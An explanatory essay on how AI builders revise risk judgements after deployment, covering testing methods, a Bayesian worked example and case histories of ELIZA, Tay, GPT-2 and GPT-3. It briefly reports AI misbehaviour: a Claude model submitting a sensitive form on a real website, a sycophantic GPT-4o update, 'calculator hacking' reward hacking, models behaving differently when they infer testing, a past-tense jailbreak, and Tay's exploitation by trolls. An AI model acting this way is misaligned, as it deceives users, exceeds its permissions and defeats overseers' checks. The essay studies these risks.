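# Why AI Builders Change Their Minds About Risk After Deployment

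## What counts as a change of mind, and what builders test before launch

People who build AI systems often revise their pre-release view of the risks once other people start using the systems. This has been happening for about as long as there have been chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the mid-1960s and was surprised by how people took to it. Companies have since had similar experiences with recommender systems, which choose the next video or post a person sees, and with language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write replies. Builders have discovered harms that nobody had listed, and have also found that some harms they feared have barely appeared.

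Whether the builders could have known sooner varies a lot from case to case and depends on how one defines deployment, risk and a change of mind.

### Builders, deployment and risk

A *builder* is a person or organisation that designs, trains or launches an AI system. Examples include Weizenbaum and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. An organisation has no single mind, and in several of the best documented cases some of the staff knew things that the company did not act on.

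*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines *deployment* as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. This leaves open whether a company's own staff count as users, but they should. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that the risks of the most advanced models depend on how their developers use them internally. An evaluation with a live internet connection is also partly a deployment, because a system can affect outsiders who have no access to it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal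 use* (2026) describes the company's model Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

*Launch* is a narrower term than *deployment*. It means the moment a builder opens a system to its whole intended audience. Small trials with real users are deployment in the strict sense, but they come before launch.

Bengio and colleagues define *risk* in the usual way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A builder can therefore revise a risk estimate by changing either part. The number of users also matters. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. At a thousand conversations a day, it would give one about every three years, while at a hundred million a day the same software would give a hundred daily.

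### Beliefs, positions and procedures

"The company changed its mind" can describe three different events. A person there may come to believe something new. The company may change its stated position, meaning what it publishes or tells a regulator. Or it may change its procedures, including what it measures, who has to sign off and which test results stop a launch.

Builders' beliefs about a risk and their pre-launch tests change separately, and one often lags behind the other. OpenAI concedes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, even though people at the company had been discussing it before an update made it worse.

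The evidence for each also differs in quality. Public statements are easy to make, and lawyers may have drafted them. A new launch requirement takes time and money, so it is better evidence that someone's estimate of the risk changed, although bad press or a regulator can force one on people who still think the danger is small. Evidence of private beliefs comes mostly from memos, memoirs and testimony, often years later and from people with a reason to appear to have foreseen the problem. A case is well supported when two of these kinds of evidence agree.

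Revisions also differ in content. A builder may notice a new risk, raise or lower its estimate of a known one, or re-rank its risks, even without adding any new ones. The ranking matters because it decides where a limited safety staff spends its time. One document can report several of these changes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and similar abuses of its language model GPT-3, and then met a much wider range of misuse. The company had not anticipated some of these misuses and had underestimated how common others would be.

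It is easiest to miss the cases where builders decide a risk is smaller than they thought, because companies write post-mortems about things that went wrong and rarely about disasters that didn't happen. The written record therefore overstates how often builders learn after launch that a risk is worse than expected.

### The usual checks

Builders of language models now run a fairly standard set of checks before launch. OpenAI's 2025 account of its process includes most of them.

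An *offline evaluation* runs the system on a fixed set of prompts or data, with no live users. It costs little to run, and a builder can repeat it on every version and compare the scores. However, it measures behaviour only on those prompts. When OpenAI looked for academic test sets that matched the misuse it was seeing in 2022, it found some that covered only a small part of the problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others that grouped everything together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, or prompts written in a different style from those of real users. Small changes of wording can also affect the results. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

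Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warmer. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only during deployment. That seems too strong, because the researchers found the errors by testing for them. The example shows that standard benchmarks were the wrong test, which is a more hopeful conclusion.

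Two further problems are harder to fix with better questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. People also change how they use a system as they get used to it, so no fixed set of prompts contains the ones they will write after three months with the product. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues that a benchmark score therefore does not estimate behaviour in deployment, because users adapt to the model, which makes it part of the process that generates the data.

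In an *expert trial*, people who know how the system ought to behave spend time talking to it. This is valuable because they can notice problems that no one has defined a metric for. But the result is an impression, and the people deciding whether to launch have no obvious way to weigh it against a favourable number. The testers are also few, and they resemble each other more than they resemble the public.

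*Red teaming* means having people or programs try to make the system fail before others do. Unlike a fixed test set, a red team can adapt its attacks when it finds a weak spot. It can show that a failure is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how often that failure will happen. According to Bengio and colleagues, the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. They also warn against treating a lack of findings as evidence of low risk, since red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little time or access. A team that imitates attackers may also never test what happens when an ordinary user becomes too attached to the product.

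A small *A/B test* gives two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of real users and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, the builder can attribute a difference between them to the new version rather than to a holiday or a news event. If the builder counts only thumbs-up ratings and return visits, which show what people like, a harmful change that users enjoy will look like an improvement. A week-long test also cannot detect effects that take months to appear.

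Tests before launch can miss rare harms simply because they cover too few conversations. If a tester observes *n* independent conversations and finds no case of some harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the standard 95% upper bound for zero observed events. After ten thousand conversations without a case, the rate could therefore still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 cases across a hundred million conversations. This calculation also assumes that someone would recognise the harm on seeing it, which aggregate ratings do not guarantee.

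In a *staged release*, the builder widens access in steps so that it can notice problems at small scale. OpenAI began GPT-3 as a private beta and tried riskier uses with a handful of customers first. It had capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it thought the danger was long misleading articles, but one of these pilots showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. A staged release can reveal user behaviour that testers would not have thought to imitate. However, developers who apply for a beta don't represent the teenagers or people in distress who may use the system later. The method also works only if the builder reviews the results and can still withdraw the system.

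The distinction between testing a model before launch and monitoring it afterward has become less clear since then. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing as ways of measuring a model.

### How much should a passed test change a belief?

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why builders can pass their own tests, launch in good faith, and change their minds within days.

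Suppose a builder thinks there is a 10% chance that its new chatbot has a serious flaw. A chatbot without the flaw passes the builder's tests 90% of the time, and one with the flaw passes 70% of the time. If the chatbot passes, how likely should the builder now think the flaw is?

Out of 1,000 chatbots in this position, 100 would have the flaw, and 70 of those would pass. Of the 900 without the flaw, 810 would pass. So 70 of the 880 that pass would have the flaw, which is just under 8%. A pass lowers the builder's estimate of the chance of a flaw by only about two points from 10%, because the chatbot was likely to pass either way.

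Suppose a pattern of complaints appears after launch, one that would occur 80% of the time if a chatbot had the flaw and 2% of the time if it didn't. About 56 of the 70 flawed chatbots that passed and 16 of the 810 sound ones would produce these complaints. The chance that this chatbot has the flaw is now 56 out of roughly 72, or about 78%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The update depends on how likely the evidence is if the flaw exists, divided by how likely it is if the flaw does not. That ratio was 70 to 90 for the passed test, which is close to even, and 80 to 2, or forty to one, for the complaints.

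If the users had produced no such pattern, the same calculation would have lowered the estimate from 8% to under 2%, a much bigger drop than the tests produced. The calculation also shows how colleagues can look at the same complaints and still disagree. Someone who had started at 1% would end up at about 24%, and might reasonably want to wait for more data while the first person wants to pull the product.

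The least reliable number in the example is the 2%. A product with hundreds of millions of users will attract alarming anecdotes even if nothing is wrong with it. If a sound chatbot would draw a similar pattern of complaints 40% of the time, the same evidence raises the estimate only to about 15%. After a bad week, much of the argument inside companies is in effect about how often a sound product would draw such complaints.

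If builders had used a better test, one that a flawed chatbot passed only 10% of the time, a pass would have cut the estimate to about 1%, and nine in ten flawed chatbots would have failed before release. So it matters whether such a test existed.

### Three classes of evidence

The evidence behind a revision falls into one of three classes, according to when the builder could have had it.

*Evidence in hand* is a warning that someone in or near the organisation had before launch, such as an expert tester's unease, an internal memo or a published paper on the same flaw. If the builder launched anyway, it either didn't listen to the warning or made a poor decision about it, and more testing might not have helped.

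*Obtainable evidence* is a warning that a test feasible at the time would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI give an unusually clear example. They took past ChatGPT conversations, which the company already had, removed the identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. They found in retrospect that auditing such replies would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before launch. Calculator hacking was a new form of reward hacking, in which a model gets its training score through a shortcut.

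*Evidence only from use* is a finding that no feasible test would have produced before real use. Builders invoke this class most readily after an embarrassment, so it deserves the most suspicion. But it is possible to be too suspicious, because almost any failure looks testable in hindsight. It is fair to count evidence as obtainable before launch if a method for finding it existed, the builder had the resources to use it, and someone at the time had a reason to try it. Evidence that a small trial with real users would have revealed also counts as obtainable, since the builder could still have held back the launch.

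One flaw can fall into two classes. A test had been able to reveal calculator hacking, but when Williams and colleagues used their method to forecast how often it would occur in the later model GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They trace most of the error to differences between their simulation and the live product, and think better engineering could remove much of it. If they are right, builders will soon be able to learn before launch some of what they could learn only from use in early 2026.

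The main cases, in order of date:

| Date | System | Builder | Source of the new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1976 | ELIZA | Joseph Weizenbaum, MIT | Users confiding in a simple program |
| From 2012 | YouTube recommendations | Google | Ranking by engagement |
| March 2016 | Tay | Microsoft | Hostile users |
| From 2018 | Facebook's feed | Facebook, now Meta | Ranking by engagement |
| 2019–2022 | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | OpenAI | Misuse, feared and actual |
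| February 2023 | Bing Chat | Microsoft | Long conversations |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Training on user approval |
| 2025–2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Rare harms in a very large population |
| 2025–2026 | Claude and other AI agents | Anthropic and others | Models that take actions |

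## Users who confided in a simple program: ELIZA, 1962 to 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA ran on a shared mainframe at MIT, and people typed to it on electric typewriters connected to the mainframe. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, made it answer roughly as a psychotherapist would, and people told it personal things. The tendency to read more understanding into a program than it has is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

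Weizenbaum later became one of the most prominent critics of AI. He published on the subject before, during and after ELIZA, so readers can check his later account of how he changed his mind against what he wrote at the time.

### How DOCTOR produced a reply

A *script* was a list of keywords, each with its own rules. A *decomposition rule* was a pattern that split a sentence into numbered parts, and a *reassembly rule* built a reply from those parts and some stock words. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) includes both the DOCTOR script and a sample conversation, so a reader can trace a reply from start to finish.

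At one point the user typed that the program was not very aggressive, but that she thought it didn't want her to notice that.

1. The program went through the words from left to right and looked each one up among its keywords. "You" was a keyword. The script also swapped "you" for "I".
2. At "but" the program discarded the rest of the sentence, because it already had a keyword. That left "I are not very aggressive".
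3. It tried the decomposition rules for "you" in order. The first was (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, and it did not fit. The second, (0 I ARE 0), did. It split the sentence into four parts, of which the first was empty and the fourth was "not very aggressive".
4. The program took the first reassembly rule for that pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4), and put the fourth part in place of the number.

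The typewriter printed "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE". A little later the user typed "You are afraid of me". This matched the same pattern, but the program cycled through its reassembly rules to avoid repetition, so this time it asked whether it pleased her to believe that.

When a sentence had several keywords, the program used the one with the highest rank. "Everybody" outranked "I", because people who say "everybody" usually have someone in particular in mind. When a sentence had no keyword, the program printed a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON" or went back to something stored earlier. At the end of the sample conversation, the user typed only "Bullies", and the program printed a question about whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. This apparent insight came from a sentence about the boyfriend that the program had saved near the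 start and used because "Bullies" matched nothing in the script.

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can act as if he knows "almost nothing of the real world" without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a reason for asking. Users explained away ELIZA's ignorance in the same way.

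Weizenbaum wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that first-time users were also instructed to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and stay in that role. The replies got worse very quickly if users left the role. This weakens the evidence about confiding, since someone who has agreed to act as a patient and then types something intimate is partly following instructions.

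### Four accounts of the same illusion

Weizenbaum wrote about this kind of illusion before he built a chatbot. In 1962, while working at General Electric, he published a two-page magazine article, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku. In its opening, which Shrager (2024) reproduces in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Weizenbaum argued that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is trying to fool some observers for some time. He suggested measuring the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. He was being sarcastic about his field, but he clearly already believed that simple programs could fool people.

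Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by saying that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and he wanted this to happen to ELIZA. He reported that some users had been "very hard to convince" that it was not human. He then remarked on how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and added, "A certain danger lurks there."

In the sentences before that line, which Shrager quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever interpreted the output had to judge whether to believe it. His stated worry was that people would credit machines with good judgment. He did not mention emotional attachment, though the line can be read as a warning about lonely people and chatbots.

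In the 1967 paper, Weizenbaum described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, one day asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine", he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and asked him to leave the room. He offered the story as evidence of how successfully the program kept up its illusion.

He did see a fault in that success: the program hid its misunderstandings. His newer scripts were meant to reveal them. One calculated areas, and when a user asked for the area of a ball, it first asked whether to treat the ball as a circle or a sphere. He said psychotherapy was not his field, but that the work might conceivably lead to some therapeutic developments. He raised no moral objection to automated therapy, but thought enormous technical problems would delay it for a very long time.

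In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum returned to his secretary and other users, and wrote that he had not realised short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes another passage, in which he recalled being "startled" at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved.

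Weizenbaum described the secretary's request in almost the same way in 1967 and 1976, but he first took it as evidence that the program worked and later as a symptom of a problem.

The 1976 reading goes beyond the evidence. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, so she was not deluded about that. She may have felt that it understood her, but she may also simply not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing. Berry cites the digital media scholar Nick Montfort's observation that DOCTOR's conversations were printed on paper, which made a session something like a diary. People want to keep their diaries private even though they don't think a diary understands them.

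Nobody has found the secretary's own account. The story comes only from Weizenbaum, whom she asked to leave the room, and he drew opposite lessons from it at different times. Still, it counts against his 1966 remedy, which was to dispel a program's magic by explaining how it works. The secretary had watched him build ELIZA, so if explanation were enough, she should have been among the last people to want to be alone with it.

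### What came between

Other people took DOCTOR more seriously as therapy than Weizenbaum, its author, did. By 1967 Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had been Weizenbaum's friend and collaborator, was proposing to use conversational programs with real patients. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life...*, Colby thought such tools would work well because people would find them hard to tell from a human therapist. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined networks of computer terminals, like large telephone booths, where people could talk to an automated therapist for a few dollars a session.

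Weizenbaum later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that "the real break" with his colleagues came over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic value. In 1984 he said he detested computerised psychiatry. This objection explains much of his change of mind, but Colby's proposal cannot be the whole cause, because Weizenbaum already knew about it in 1967 and answered it calmly.

His politics also played a part. He opposed the Vietnam War and MIT's military research, and he objected that officers who did not understand their computers were in effect letting the computers choose which villages to bomb. In 1966 he had written of the "ultimately responsible human interpreter" of "What the machine says", but in a 1972 passage that Berry quotes, he wrote that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says". His concern had shifted from credibility to the lack of anyone who would answer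 for a decision. In *Partisan Review*, Weizenbaum (1975) argued that programmers' absolute power over the worlds inside their machines corrupted them.

He had also changed his mind about understanding. In the 1967 paper, he argued that no human fully understands another, so the only sensible question was whether a machine understood well enough for some purpose. By that standard, he concluded, his programs had "understood what they were being told". He added that people who thought machines could never understand certain ideas could mean at most that they judged the purposes behind those ideas inappropriate for machines. He seems to have meant this to deflate their objection, but by 1976 he held a position close to it himself. He wrote that computers might reach correct decisions in court or in psychiatry, but always on "bases no human being should be willing to accept".

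John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent". He replied that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". On that view, a clinical trial could settle the question. Weizenbaum held that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they could, so a successful trial would not have changed his mind.

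After 1967, Weizenbaum came to think that confiding in ELIZA was worse than he had believed, but none of these texts suggests he had learned that more people did it than he had thought. He raised his estimate of the risk's severity and left its probability roughly unchanged. Users' behavior gave him the example, but most of his reasons for the new judgment came from elsewhere.

### Did Weizenbaum build ELIZA to study its users?

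Jeff Shrager, a Stanford researcher who wrote a widely copied version of ELIZA in the programming language BASIC, argues that Weizenbaum already feared that people would misinterpret computers and built ELIZA as a platform for studying how they do it, with DOCTOR only as a demonstration. He thinks the usual story overlooks this purpose.

Shrager's evidence starts with the title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "For the Study of Natural Language Communication". The paper also lists possible experiments on what makes users believe in the program. The MIT archives hold an outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a companion paper he never finished, about people who think the other party has understood them when it has grasped only a fragment.

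Shrager reports that Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the consulting company Bolt Beranek and Newman, then wrote his own version of the demonstration from the published description, and that it spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A BASIC version reached home computer owners in 1977. Most people who later used "ELIZA" were therefore using someone else's version of DOCTOR, and Weizenbaum had no control over who used it or how.

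If Shrager is right, Weizenbaum foresaw the risk rather than discovering it by watching users, and he built an instrument to measure it. That makes it more puzzling that he didn't take the measurements.

Archival work supports part of this. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Shrager, describe the findings behind their book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026). They located the original source code at MIT in 2021 and have since documented at least five versions of the program. They also found other scripts, including a mathematics tutor, one on the poems of Barry Spacks, and a parody of Richard Nixon. In the book, they argue that ELIZA was a general platform that people have confused with its most famous script.

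It seems well established that ELIZA was a general platform. But a general platform is not necessarily one for studying misinterpretation, and much of the recorded use was for teaching. Weizenbaum's own recollections also suggest several motives. In an interview published in 1993, he said that he had put all his tricks in a bundle and "started this ELIZA business", and he described his 1962 article as establishing him as a "charlatan or con man". The evidence shows that he saw the research use early, but it is much weaker evidence that he built the program for that purpose.

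The famous conversation about the boyfriend was one of two dialogues that Weizenbaum submitted with the 1966 paper, and the other was rather dull, according to *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024). Archived copies of the famous one carry handwritten edits. Marino and Berry do not think he made it up, but suggest that he used it to tune the system towards more striking exchanges. They also found that the printed paper lists only the comma and the full stop as places where the program cuts a sentence, although the published replies are possible only if it also cuts at "but". The best-known record of someone confiding in ELIZA was therefore selected and polished, so it cannot show what a typical user did.

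### What a study in 1966 could have found

Weizenbaum had what he needed for an experiment. The typewriters produced transcripts, and the program gave every user the same treatment. He had already asked in his paper how much the initial instructions mattered, and what users would come to believe about the program if they knew from the start that it was a machine.

With the means available at the time, Weizenbaum could have recruited a few dozen people and told them all that they were typing to a program. He could have asked half, chosen at random, to play a patient and given the others no role. He could also have left some of them alone and sat in the room with the rest. Comparing what they typed, and asking afterwards what they thought the program had understood, would have helped greatly to distinguish play-acting, ordinary shyness and real belief. The study need not have been large. If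 one person in ten reacted as the secretary did, a group of thirty would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one such person.

Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch, who worked at a psychiatric laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital, did have people use the program. They ran Weizenbaum's version of ELIZA with a script called YapYap, and described the work in *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input* (1967). They valued the program because it held one side of a conversation constant. They noticed that its plausible replies led to disputes about whether the computer was intelligent, and worried that these might "distract attention" from what they could learn about communication from the machine. Although they had users and transcripts, they were studying communication rather than the disputes.

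The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had come close to the question in the late 1950s, when he told volunteers that they were trying out an alternative form of psychotherapy. They asked a "counselor" yes-or-no questions about their personal problems through a microphone, and the answers were random. The volunteers found sense in them anyway. They often felt that they knew what the counselor had meant, and when an answer puzzled them, they waited for later ones to clear it up. Garfinkel worked with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968, and then with a similar program in Los Angeles, but never published the research.

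Garfinkel thought such people were not deluded but were doing what everyone does in conversation, which is to assume that the other person's replies have a point and look for it. Weizenbaum himself wrote something similar in 1966, when he described the sense of being understood as the speaker's own contribution. This explanation fits the evidence better than "delusional thinking" does. It is also less reassuring, because everyone needs this habit to talk to other people and will bring it to any program that can carry on a conversation.

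A 1966 study that observed people at a typewriter for an hour still could not have shown what happens to someone who returns to a program every night for months, as some people now do with chatbots. Weizenbaum and McCarthy also could not have learned from it whether a therapy that worked would be acceptable.

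## Misjudging hostile users: Tay, GPT-2 and GPT-3

ELIZA's users helped the program by looking for sense in whatever it printed. Other users want a system to fail or to do something its builder forbids. A builder who has watched only cooperative users has little basis for predicting what hostile ones will do.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Testers mostly sample typical behaviour, while attackers search for the worst case and share what works. Suppose one ordinary message in 100,000 triggers some flaw. Testers who send 10,000 ordinary messages have about a 10% chance of seeing it. After launch, at a million messages a day, users would trigger it by accident about ten times a day. But if one person works out the trigger and posts it, and a thousand others each send it twenty times, they will cause 20,000 failures that day.

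Motive is even harder to forecast, because the builder has to guess what strangers will want enough to put hours into, and testing the software can't reveal that. Microsoft underestimated how motivated people would be to abuse its chatbot Tay in 2016, while OpenAI overestimated this for GPT-2 in 2019, at least for the kinds of abuse it worried about most.

### Tay

Microsoft built Tay, a chatbot that imitated the slang of a teenage girl, to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. People could talk to it on Twitter, in public or by direct message. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and intended it to keep learning from its conversations after launch.

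In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote that the team had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay to make talking to it "a positive experience". Tests with that aim are good at finding where a chatbot bores or offends well-meaning users, but they are much less informative about people who would enjoy making it praise Hitler.

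Microsoft also drew confidence from XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had launched in China in 2014, which some 40 million people were using. Many confided in it much as people had in ELIZA. An article from Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that people turned to XiaoIce when they were heartbroken or had lost a job, and often told it that they loved it.

If each of XiaoIce's 40 million users had held one conversation and none had produced a particular harm, the 3/*n* rule would put that harm's true rate below about one in 13 million. But that limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the sample, and XiaoIce's users were not trying to wreck it. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, pointed out that XiaoIce had never faced the kind of abuse Tay received, and that Microsoft seemed to have overlooked how abusive Twitter often was. Lee's own account makes this harder to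 excuse, because it shows that Microsoft knew the audience had changed. He wrote that the company had wondered whether such a chatbot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment", which is a question about whether the new audience would like the product.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay went live on Wednesday, 23 March 2016, and for a few hours it exchanged harmless jokes with a growing number of followers. Then someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to its account and encouraged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone write a tweet and have the chatbot publish it.

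Within 16 hours Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times, or about 100 times a minute, far too fast for staff to read each tweet before it went out. Microsoft suspended the account. Lee had apologised by Friday evening, Vanian (2016) reported for Fortune in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

The repeat function accounts for only some of the offensive tweets. According to IEEE Spectrum, Tay also picked up some of the trolls' language and used it unprompted. When a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay mentioned Hitler in its reply. One person could exploit the repeat function with a single message, whereas teaching Tay bad habits probably took many people and some time. Lee referred only to "a vulnerability" without specifying which he meant.

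### Would a few hired adversaries have found the flaw?

Testers told to make Tay embarrass Microsoft would almost certainly have found the repeat function. Microsoft had built it, so they could have started from a list of Tay's features, and the trolls found it within hours without one. Even if Microsoft had hired only six testers for an afternoon, and each had an independent one-in-three chance of thinking of this trick, the chance that at least one would have thought of it is about 91%.

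Lee said in defence that the team had prepared for many types of abuse but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". This is partly fair, because any list of attacks has gaps, and the attack that gets through one will always look obvious afterwards. But Microsoft could have obtained evidence of the danger before release. Trying to break software before releasing it was already ordinary practice in computer security, Microsoft could easily afford it, and Twitter's reputation was a reason to do it. Zoë Quinn, a game developer who had often been a target of online abuse, made this criticism at the time, tweeting that designers who weren't asking how someone could use their product to hurt people had failed.

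It is less clear whether a few hired adversaries would have found the learning problem. Six people in an afternoon might not have changed Tay's behavior enough for anyone to notice. Microsoft could have simulated a crowd with scripted accounts, but only if it already suspected the problem. It might also have removed the repeat function, launched with more confidence, and then run into the learning problem anyway. Hiring adversaries would probably have prevented the worst of the first day, but Tay might still have caused trouble over the following month.

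Lee concluded that builders "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes", and that they often need to work with many people in public. This may well be true, but Tay is poor evidence for it, because Microsoft could have found the main flaw in private.

Microsoft changed its practice after Tay. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shut down conversations about politics and religion and left the chat if the user persisted. This change is stronger evidence than the apology that the company had raised its estimate of the risk. It was also a crude fix, because a chatbot that avoids religion can't discuss harmless topics such as a sister's church wedding.

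### GPT-2 and the disinformation that did not come

Three years later, Tay was the standard example of what unskilled troublemakers could do to an AI system. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) cited it as such in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* when explaining OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. GPT-2 did not learn from its users, so they thought it unlikely that anyone would corrupt it the way trolls had corrupted Tay. They were more worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abuse on social media.

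OpenAI therefore released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the values adjusted during training), came out in February 2019. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Between releases, OpenAI worked with four universities and research institutes and watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

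The fear that people would misuse GPT-2 was reasonable. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell hand-picked news stories written by GPT-2 and showed them to people. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce ideologically consistent text.

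OpenAI's monitors found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but hardly anyone attempting it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed most of the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Some discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the monitors saw no code. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that threats from less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

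Companies rarely publish such explicit downward revisions. Solaiman and colleagues had sorted potential attackers into three tiers: people with few skills or resources, people who could program moderately well, and highly skilled groups such as those that states sponsor. They lowered their estimate for only the first two tiers. They acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals were hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

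The evidence is also weaker because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months. OpenAI had released those first because it considered them less dangerous. The Cornell results partly offset this weakness, since the 774-million-parameter version had been available since August and people found its stories about as credible as the largest version's.

OpenAI also had less reason to keep withholding GPT-2 because students at Brown University had already published a similar model, which anyone determined to misuse one could get. Builders who stage a release cannot count on keeping control of the model in the meantime. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a later example, the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI began offering hosted access.

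Few people misused GPT-2, even though it could write believable fake news. Solaiman and colleagues thought this was because it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages out of the model without a lot of human supervision. They predicted that this difficulty would encourage someone to build a public service for producing synthetic text at scale, which unskilled people could then abuse. OpenAI opened such a service seven months later.

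### GPT-3 and the length limits

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving people access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets outside developers send requests to a model on the company's computers. OpenAI could now observe how people used the model, instead of searching forums for people who might be using a downloaded copy.

By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had also expected people to write malware with its programming model Codex. Spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies were among the cases that had featured less prominently in its risk assessments.

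OpenAI had some evidence beforehand that people would use its model to produce spam and racist text. Its monitors had seen people discussing spam in 2019, and Tay had shown how many people would put effort into getting a machine to produce racist text. But OpenAI did not know how common these abuses would be compared with political disinformation, and it probably could not have found out without real customers.

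OpenAI found in its pilot that capping output length did little to reduce policy violations. The caps were a sensible safeguard based on a mistaken view of the attacker. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. A model could save them most of that work, so a cap seemed likely to deny propagandists what they most wanted.

A length limit can prevent only violations that need a long output. If five violations in a hundred do, a limit that stopped all five would still leave ninety-five, and users may be able to get around it by requesting an article one section at a time. A pitch for a fake cure fits in a paragraph, and role-play proceeds in short turns. OpenAI came to believe that short content that amplified misleading material, or increased engagement with it, could be the greater risk.

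The pilot results support only part of that conclusion. OpenAI ran its pilots with a small number of customers, who are unlikely to have included foreign propagandists. A count of violations also gives a racist joke the same weight as a coordinated campaign. The results are therefore good evidence that the limits did little about everyday violations, but almost no evidence of how they affected the influence operations they were meant to stop.

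### Misuse that nobody detects

These findings are reassuring, but they may have missed some misuse. GPT-2 ran on people's own computers, and a competent intelligence service does not discuss its plans on a public forum. Even a company that offers its model through an API may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different companies' models for different steps.

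AI-written text can also circulate in public without readers knowing. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics of undisclosed AI commenters that University of Zurich researchers ran in a Reddit debating forum for about four months without the forum's permission. The researchers eventually disclosed what they had done, which a propagandist would not do.

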